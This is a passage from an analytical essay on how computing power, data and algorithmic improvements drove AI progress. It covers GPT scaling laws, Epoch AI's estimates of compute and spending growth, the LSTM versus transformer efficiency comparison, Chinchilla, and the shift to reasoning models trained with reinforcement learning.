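Rectified units mainly save computing power, so a researcher with a faster machine could have managed without them. Dropout is harder to replace with computing power, because it limits memorisation, which tends to get worse as a network grows. More labelled pictures would have helped with this, unlike more computation on the same pictures.

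The new techniques were in place within about five years of the hardware and the data, as the middle claim predicts. AlexNet's basic design had existed since the 1980s, so its success also suggests that a good method can look like a failure for decades because nobody can run it at the necessary size.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT models learn to predict the next token of a text. They use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and cost for three of them.

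| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2019 | May 2020 | March 2023 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | not published |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Increase over the previous model | about 100-fold | about 160-fold | about 70-fold |
| Training cost (2023 dollars) | $4,000 | $2 million | $40 million |

The costs are rough estimates. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) cites a figure of $25,000 to $50,000 for GPT-2.

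GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2, but when a user typed a few examples of a task, it could continue the pattern without any retraining, which GPT-2 could do only weakly. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous American writer Gwern, lists arithmetic, translation, anagrams and the word analogies of a US college entrance test among the tasks GPT-3 could do this way. GPT-3 gained these skills by learning to predict a very large and varied collection of text, without being programmed or separately trained for any of them.

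OpenAI also trained smaller versions of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, which allows an unusually clean comparison. The version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time. The full model, with about 13 times the parameters and training compute, almost always got them right. The additional computing power produced this skill without a new algorithm. The full model still got about nine in ten five-digit additions wrong.

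On a standard collection of newspaper text, GPT-2's average uncertainty about the next word was equivalent to a choice among 36 equally likely words. For GPT-3 the number was 21, according to the losses that Gundlach and colleagues cite. GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25%. MMLU is now too easy to distinguish between the best current models.

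The step to GPT-4 is weaker evidence than the step to GPT-3. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or design, and it trained the model on people's judgements of its answers as well as on text. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from computing power alone.

### What ten times more computing power buys

Researchers measure a language model's prediction error by its loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token is −ln p, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. A scaling law predicts this average from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

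L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next word. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term as the amount of training text grows. In its 2022 Chinchilla study, DeepMind fitted the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

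Training compute in FLOP is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The imaginary model described earlier, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A developer with ten times as much compute could make both N and D about 3.2 times as large.

| Training compute | Size term | Data term | Loss |
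|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.074 | 0.094 | 1.858 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.050 | 0.068 | 1.808 |
| 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.034 | 0.049 | 1.773 |

Ten times the computing power lowers the loss by less than 3%. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 15.6% to 16.4%, while a perfect predictor would reach only 18.5%. Each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining gap between the model's loss and a perfect predictor's.

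Gundlach and colleagues use a version of the law for developers who divide their computing power well between size and data. With C as the training compute, it is

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

According to this formula, halving the part above the floor takes nearly 90 times the computing power. Exponential growth in computing power therefore improves prediction steadily but by shrinking amounts, like the shrinking rating gains of the later chess programs.

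These laws have predicted loss well. OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. The floor is less certain. DeepMind fitted its law to models with no more than 16 billion parameters, and when Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the same data, they put the floor at about 1.82. The difference between the two estimates is larger than the drop in loss from a hundredfold increase in computing power in the example.

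Earlier scaling laws included no minimum loss. Gwern used one to project a loss of about 1.24 for a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute. He also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have compared a figure in bits with one in natural-logarithm units. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter.

### Lower error and human-level ability

The formula contains no term for reasoning, planning or anything else people might want from a model. Gwern gives the best argument that low error nevertheless requires intelligence. A model learning to predict text first picks up letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words tend to occur together. After that, most of its remaining errors concern meaning. A model needs some representation of how the world works to predict whether ice cream in a freezer will melt, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago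 will speak again.

On this view, the last small reductions in error matter most. Gwern calculated that a model that always chose the right pronoun for a named person would improve on one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the difference. He estimated human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and asked how anyone could deny that a model understood text if it could predict it that well.

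He had doubts about the argument himself. He thought that reaching such a low error might take more text than exists or a different design, and that the model might keep memorising facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 removed some of his doubts, because its error kept falling as forecast and new abilities appeared.

A direct comparison with people has since weakened the argument. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) had people and language models guess the next token of ordinary text, and the people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a model far below human level at intellectual work. People rarely have to predict text word by word, and a model can improve its predictions a lot by learning the habits of millions of writers, which has little to do with proving a theorem or running a company. So a model can predict text with a lower average error than people and still lack abilities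 they have.

Even where ability improves as loss falls, the two don't change at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the relation between loss and MMLU scores. As loss falls, scores barely change at first, then climb quickly and level off. The climb looks steeper on tasks with several steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes five steps in a row 33% of the time, but at 95% per step the figure is 77%. A smooth improvement in prediction can therefore look like a rapid jump in ability. The scaling law doesn't predict when such a climb will come. Gwern, answering an imaginary questioner, wrote that he didn't know what abilities a further fall in loss would bring, and that as far as he knew nobody else did either.

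Gundlach and colleagues raise a different limit. A model that learns from human text gets closer and closer to imitating it, but this imitation requires only a limited number of abilities. They exclude models that learn from trial and error or from their own output, and the formula may not hold for those models.

### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew a general rule from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers tend to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps for a while, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes these programs. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, for example, programs with hand-built knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that used much more computation.

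Some researchers have had the same experience more recently. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie recalls spending months at Oxford on carefully designed vision systems. In early 2021, a simple system trained with far more computing power outperformed them, and he spent an afternoon walking around a park in shock.

Sutton still assumes that somebody will find the general methods. He names search and learning as the two that seem able to use unlimited computation, and writes that in speech recognition, computing power became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Modern vision networks also keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same detector across a whole image. Sutton's rule helps researchers choose between methods, but it doesn't guarantee that a suitable method exists for every ability or predict how long it will take to find one. His examples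 all come from fields where such a method was eventually found. The computing power to simulate a worm's nervous system has been available for about forty years, but no general method has yet made up for the missing measurements.

Gwern's bolder "strong scaling hypothesis" predicts that once researchers have found a design that keeps improving with size, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour simply by training larger networks. Despite its name, this is closer to the middle claim than the strong one, because it applies only after somebody has found such a design. In the 2000s Gwern had dismissed the idea as numerology, partly because no such general algorithm existed then. By 2020 he had changed his mind, writing, "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come".

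He contrasted this view with a weaker hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind. Under that hypothesis, human-level AI requires several more inventions, roughly one for each major function of the brain, and computing power is mainly a tool for finding them. GPT-3's success is consistent with both views, since large models would keep getting better under either one. The views differ on whether a larger GPT would be enough to reach human-level AI or would level off until researchers added something.

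Gwern went further in one passage, suggesting that older recurrent networks would probably have worked too with more computing power, and that transformers mostly reduced the amount needed. If he is right, even the choice of design mattered less than it seems, and the GPT models are better evidence for the strong claim than they appear from their history.

### How much was Moore's law

Sutton gave the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason for his lesson. But the computing power used to train the GPT models grew much faster than its cost fell. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

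Cheaper hardware explains the smaller part of this. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.36 to 1.66). The older estimate was 1.3, and growth is faster now partly because buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips after mid-2024. The measure counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one, so developers' move to lower-precision numbers does not inflate it. But it uses the chips' advertised peak speeds, and it prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made.

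The rest of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. The cost of training the leading models has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Multiplying this by 1.49, the yearly gain from cheaper hardware, gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide up growth that multiplies, spending accounts for about three quarters and cheaper hardware for one quarter. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 roughly fits this split, since GPT-4 used 68 times the training compute at about 20 times the cost.

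Longer training runs add to spending, because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI also divided the growth in computing power by physical cause, using leading models from 2018 onward. Each year, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of the run by 1.53. More chips therefore account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for about a quarter. Faster chips also cost more, so the 1.41 figure does not measure the improvement in price-performance, although the two rates happen to be close.

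Over ten years, the difference between these rates becomes enormous.

| Growth per year | Increase after ten years |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times (close to Moore's law) | about 29-fold |
| 1.49 times (AI chips per dollar) | about 54-fold |
| 3.5 times (spending on training) | about 280,000-fold |
| 5 times (training compute) | about 9.8 million-fold |

If the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, a developer with a constant budget would need about 48 years to reach the increase in the last row. GPT-4 took about 11,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2. If OpenAI had kept to GPT-2's budget and waited for prices to fall at that rate, it would have trained a model on GPT-4's scale in about 2046. It was able to release GPT-4 in 2023 because investors paid for the additional compute.

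This is a problem for any forecast based on price-performance alone. Kurzweil and Moravec asked when a fixed sum would buy enough computing, but the amount spent on training large models changed more than the price of computing. Higher spending can also make advances more sudden. Training compute rose 160-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in 15 months, an increase that Moore's law would have taken nearly 15 years to provide. The computing power was already available. In October 2019 DeepMind published AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, which had taken about a third as much training compute as GPT-3 would. Gwern called this unused capacity a hardware overhang and thought that organisations lacked the conviction to use it. The same thing happened after the decades Moravec described, when AI research stayed at 1 MIPS.

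This kind of overhang lasts only until developers use most of the available hardware. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so their computing power could still grow faster than the world total. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Once the largest developers use most of the world's chips, their growth will have to slow towards that rate unless production speeds up. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, which makes further acceleration difficult.

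Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Beyond a certain length, a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months, which the leading models may reach around 2027. Spending on a single run can keep growing for longer. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest run with a known figure, cost about $500 million in 2025. If costs grew 3.5 times a year, the same kind of project would cost about $260 billion in 2030. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the trends to continue until then. If spending stopped growing and computing power only got cheaper, by a factor of 1.4 a year, a tenfold increase in computing power would take nearly seven years instead of about 17 months.

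### Data

Training text is a separate variable in the scaling law, and more computing power does not supply it. Suppose the imaginary model had an unlimited number of parameters and the computing power to train them, but still only the same 10 trillion tokens. The size term would disappear and the data term would stay at 0.094, so the loss could not fall below 1.784. By the same formula, a developer with only 100 times the original computing power but ten times as much text would reach a lower loss, 1.773.

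The formula assumes that every token is new. Training on the same text several times helps somewhat, but each repetition helps less than the one before. A developer needs about three times as much text to make good use of ten times the computing power, so fivefold annual growth in training compute requires the amount of text to more than double each year.

Until recently the web supplied enough training text. People had written it for their own purposes, and developers only had to collect and filter it, which is why data attracted less attention than chips. But the supply is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024), a study from Epoch AI, estimates the usable stock of human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Training a model with the same proportions as the imaginary one on the whole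 stock would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly ten times as much as Grok 4's training took. At recent rates of growth, training compute would increase by that factor in less than two years.

Developers can pay people to write more text, much as ImageNet relied on people to label its pictures, but this costs far more per word than collecting existing text. They can also use models to generate text. This works best when a program can check the result, as in chess and Go, where a machine can play against itself as many times as its owner can afford.

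## Old language-model designs given modern computing power

Developers changed their methods while they were buying more computing power, so the GPT models can't show what better hardware alone would have achieved. Chess programmers could test this by running an old program on a new machine, but an old language-model design would have to be trained again from scratch, and nobody is likely to spend tens of millions of dollars on a design from 2012. Researchers have instead made estimates from published results and small experiments.

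### How much computing power a better method is worth

Researchers measure an improvement in method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computing power the old method would need to match the new one. Suppose an old design reaches a certain loss after 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training, and a new design reaches the same loss after 2 × 10¹⁸. The gain is 4. A developer who switches to the new design can get the old result with a quarter of the computing power, or use the same amount as before to train a better model.

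This gain of 4 applies to one level of performance. As with the chess programs, a better method may save more computing power at higher levels, so the gain might be 4 for a small model and 400 for a large one. It is 4 at every size only if extra computing power improves both designs at the same rate.

### A 22,000-fold gain in nine years

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered the scores of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They took the scaling law for loss and assumed that better methods make each parameter and each training token count for more every year:

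L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates a and b describe how fast methods improved. In Ho and colleagues' preferred version of the formula, the computing power needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell about threefold each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time. The version they presented at the NeurIPS conference has a wider interval of 2 to 22 months, with 90% confidence.

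At that pace, better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as multiplying computing power by about 22,000. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for nearly 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. The researchers also compared pairs of models, averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could have been made. By this measure, larger models and more data explained 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better methods explained 5% to 40%.

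These percentages don't show that a 2012 design with modern computing power would have got most of the way to GPT-3, because the formula assumes that a better method multiplies effective computing power by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues warned that some innovations may do little for small models, and that older designs can be more efficient at that scale. They also never directly observed a 22,000-fold gain, because nobody in 2014 had trained a language model with enough computing power for the comparison.

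### Taking a modern model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They built a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced its parts with older or alternative versions, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern part | Older or alternative part | Gain from the modern part |
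|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network | Rescaling them after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent with momentum | about 1.7 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Encoding from the 2017 transformer | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each block | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule for the size of each adjustment | Earlier schedules | less than 1.05 |

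Multiplying such figures together exaggerates the total, because the old parts worked better with one another than with new ones. When the researchers restored four of the older parts at once, the individual tests implied that efficiency would fall by a factor of about 3.5, but it fell by a factor of only 1.33. They compared this with putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T.

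At this small scale, the full change from an older design, the LSTM, to a modern transformer accounted for a factor of 7.9. The researchers multiplied this by estimates from other papers: 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

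### LSTMs against transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a 1997 design that was a leading choice for language until the transformer replaced it. It reads a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size summary at each step, so it has to fit more information into the same summary as a passage gets longer. A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available and computes which of them matter for each new one.

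Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, on the same web text. They included a transformer with parts close to those of 2017. With C as the training compute in FLOP, the curves they fitted are

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The transformer's loss falls more steeply than the LSTM's as training compute increases. The two curves cross at a few trillion FLOP, which a modern graphics card can do in a fraction of a second. The LSTM would be better below that point, but above it, each tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute roughly doubles the LSTM's disadvantage. The figures below follow from the two formulas.

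| Training compute of the transformer (FLOP) | What an LSTM needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | about 6 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | about 30 times as much |
| 10¹⁹ | about 130 times as much |
| 10²¹ | about 600 times as much |

Only the first two rows are near the range of the experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP and calls it heroic to extrapolate roughly five orders of magnitude further. Earlier studies also disagree about whether a design can change the slope. One on speech found that transformers improve faster than LSTMs, as here, but others on text and translation found little difference between designs.

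Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers well, but few have tried to do the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But counting FLOP understates the LSTM's disadvantage in practice, because an LSTM has to process the tokens of a training passage in order, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle, while a transformer can process them all in parallel.

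### Chinchilla and the balance between size and data

The other large gain came from changing how developers divided computing power between a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. In 2020 an OpenAI team led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to use most of any increase in computing power to make models larger. With ten times the computing power, this meant making a model about 5.4 times as large but training it on only 1.9 times as much text.

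DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the amount of training text should grow at least as fast as the model. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on more text than its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but with about the same computing power. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. The scaling law fitted in the same study explains this result.

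| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Size term in the loss | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term in the loss | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60% | 67.5% |

Most of Gopher's avoidable error came from training on too little text, and making the model larger would hardly have helped. By the same formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its training compute, a fourfold gain. The gain grows with scale because Kaplan's advice leads to a less balanced model at each larger budget. Gopher and Chinchilla were both transformers, so developers can waste computing power even with a good design.

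### An LSTM with GPT-4's budget

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the 2023 frontier. The estimate comes from a trend line for notable models, so it is far below the compute used to train GPT-4. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers multiplied compute efficiency by 352, the Chinchilla rebalancing by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. The first two gains, which grow with compute, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

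If the difference between the two designs' exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to about 35,900, even if the curves still matched the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives 6,930, twice the figure in the revised paper. But the switch to transformers and the rebalancing account for most of the total in every version, which explains why the tests on small models found so little.

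The same curves can be used to estimate roughly what hardware alone would have achieved. An LSTM trained with GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have about the same loss as a 2017-style transformer trained with 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is between the amounts used to train GPT-2 and GPT-3. This estimate extrapolates the curves much further than Gundlach and colleagues did, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Still, it suggests that an LSTM trained with GPT-4's computing power would have been much less capable than GPT-4.

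Gwern's suggestion that older recurrent networks would also have worked, given more computing power, is therefore half right. LSTMs are recurrent networks, and on the fitted curves their loss keeps falling towards the same floor as transformers' loss. But they need a growing multiple of the computing power that transformers use. While transformer budgets grew fivefold a year, LSTM budgets would have had to grow about 8.5-fold a year to keep up. As with exhaustive search in chess, the strong claim holds only if it doesn't matter when the computing power becomes affordable.

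The innovations depended just as much on computing power. According to Gundlach and colleagues, for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods was worth about 20 times more computing power, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. Someone who trained only small models that decade would have thought hardware mattered more than methods. The transformer became so valuable because developers kept training it with more compute.

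*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. If computing power stopped growing, AI capabilities would eventually stagnate, however good the algorithms became. The paper treats it as conclusively established that past progress was biased towards large scales, which seems too strong for a result that depends on such a long extrapolation.

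A gain that grows with scale also makes sudden progress less likely if researchers find the method early. The transformer's advantage was modest at 2017 compute budgets and grew as budgets rose, so developers benefited gradually over several years. If nobody had found it until LSTM training reached 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 352-fold gain would have been available at once, equal to more than three and a half years of growth in training compute at the recent rate. It is doubtful that investors would have paid for LSTMs that large. Chinchilla's fourfold gain was available immediately, but it equals only about ten months of growth.

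### How fast methods are improving now

The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability is currently falling by a factor of about 3 to 60 a year, depending on the estimate. After two years, training would take a ninth of the original computing power at the lower rate and 1/3,600 at the higher one. The researchers disagree partly because they measure different things.

Ho's threefold estimate from 2024 uses prediction error and leaves out everything developers do to a model after its initial training on text. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. This let them compare models that had no tests in common. Their main estimate was sixfold a year. Many of the scores also reflect later training, although there is too little public information about how much computing power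 that training used.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× Per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. For each of several levels on a combined test score, he identified the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the decline in compute. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell at a median rate of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold using an average that gave some levels more weight.

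| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%, later data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ability across many tests | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest training for a given test score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (80%, around a best guess of 20) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement based on earlier estimates, including later training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

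Scher measured what he calls catch-up, how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that some model already has. This is easier than producing the ability first. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and count only the small model's training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for 3% of the training compute, but someone had to train BERT first. A high rate of catch-up is therefore weak evidence of how far better methods alone would advance the best models.

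Scher's method is also unstable, with rates for individual levels ranging from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, some based on only two models. A commenter under the full post suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44. The commenter then withdrew the claim. The median seems more useful because one odd model can't change it much.

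The lower estimates also have problems. Ho's 2024 method assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Those with the most computing power may also have the best methods, which makes the two contributions hard to separate. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated rate by up to a factor of nine. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold a year, but it does so by dividing the fall in the price of running openly available models by the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists this alongside Ho's estimate and a guess of fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Their agreement is weak support for any of them, because one is about training, another is about running costs and the third is a guess.

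Summaries for policymakers reflect this uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a gain of 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho guessed about tenfold but said his answer might change from day to day. Some of his better evidence comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on MMLU. From GPT-3 and similar models, he calculated a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

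Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms. If efficiency had risen tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho thought the two designs were too similar to explain a gain that large and suspected that much of it came from better data. Developers now filter web text heavily, and they also buy and generate new material. Some of this work uses computing power to produce data, but people still have to decide what data a model needs and how to check it.

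Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers, all with the same modern design. The transformers' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the LSTM falls further behind at each size, but does not grow at all relative to a slightly older transformer. A researcher who used LSTMs as the baseline could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even in years when nobody invented a better algorithm.

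### Whether new methods need large experiments

As in chess, researchers with small computers may reject a method that works best on large ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. The opposite mistake is also common, according to Alex Paino, who worked on the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI quotes him as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers can discover either mistake only by running an expensive test.

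The transformer needed a fairly large experiment for its time. Its inventors trained the bigger version in three and a half days on eight graphics chips, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is roughly fifty times AlexNet's training compute, but only about an eightieth of GPT-2's. In 1997, when the LSTM appeared, the world's fastest supercomputer would have needed about eight months for the same work. A researcher who had thought of the transformer then could have tried it only on a much smaller scale, where its advantage would have been harder to see.

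Chinchilla depended more directly on computing power. DeepMind trained more than 400 models, some with 16 billion parameters, to find the right balance between model size and training data. The largest models in OpenAI's earlier study had about 1.5 billion parameters. The middle claim fits this case well, since the discovery came largely from running more and bigger experiments.

Many other improvements don't need such resources. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach looked at contests to train a model as quickly as possible and found that most of the progress on the medium-sized task came from scaling up innovations from the small one.

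## Reasoning models: a change of method, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Five months later it released GPT-4.5, a larger model of the older kind. OpenAI made o1 with a new training method and GPT-4.5 mainly with more computing power. The comparison is useful because the same company released both so close together.

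### Two recipes

GPT-4.5 was trained like the earlier GPT models, with most of the computing power going into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A much shorter stage, post-training, then teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) credits the improvement to more computing power and data, "along with architecture and optimization innovations", so even this model did not improve through scale alone. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's.

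A reasoning model also starts from a pre-trained network. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version for mathematics:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, with up to 12,288 tokens of working before each solution.
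2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a score, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The procedure subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts from each one. If four are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the positive attempts more likely and those in the negative attempts less likely.
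5. It repeats these steps with more problems.

Nobody has to write out a worked solution, because the program needs only the correct answer. But if all 16 attempts fail, every difference in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a pre-trained model that already gets some answers right, and it would probably have done little for GPT-2. This is another case of a decades-old idea that became useful once enough computing power had gone into something else, here pre-training.

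The other change is more computation per answer. A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so a model that answers immediately can't do more for a harder question. A model that writes out its working spreads the problem over thousands of tokens and can use each intermediate result in the next step. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through reinforcement learning to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed.

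The amount of reasoning varies enormously. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a puzzle on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000, about 1,400 times as many.

### Scores on the same tests

OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 alongside GPT-4o (an earlier model without the new training) and o3-mini (a small reasoning model). The tests included AIME, a 15-question competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

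| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |

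GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so scaling up the old method still worked. It also beat o3-mini, the reasoning model, on factual knowledge and one of the coding tests. A small network can store fewer facts, and reasoning for longer doesn't supply facts it never learned. The new method was far ahead on mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. On average, o3-mini got about 13 AIME questions right, while GPT-4.5 got between five and six.

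The o1 results include a nearly fair test of the old method. OpenAI let GPT-4o answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score from 9.3% to only 13.4%. o1 scored 74.4% with a single attempt. Its attempts were much longer than GPT-4o's, so 64 short answers may have taken a similar amount of computation. Voting is only one way to use extra computation, but the result agrees with the plateau that researchers had found in GPT-4-class models.

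The change of method, reinforcement learning, came first and made extra computing power more useful. o1's AIME score rose to 83% when the answer was chosen by a vote among 64 attempts, and to 93% when a trained scoring function chose from 1,000. A version of o1 with further training in programming scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems under contest rules, which allow 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

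### Why GPT-5 probably took less computing power

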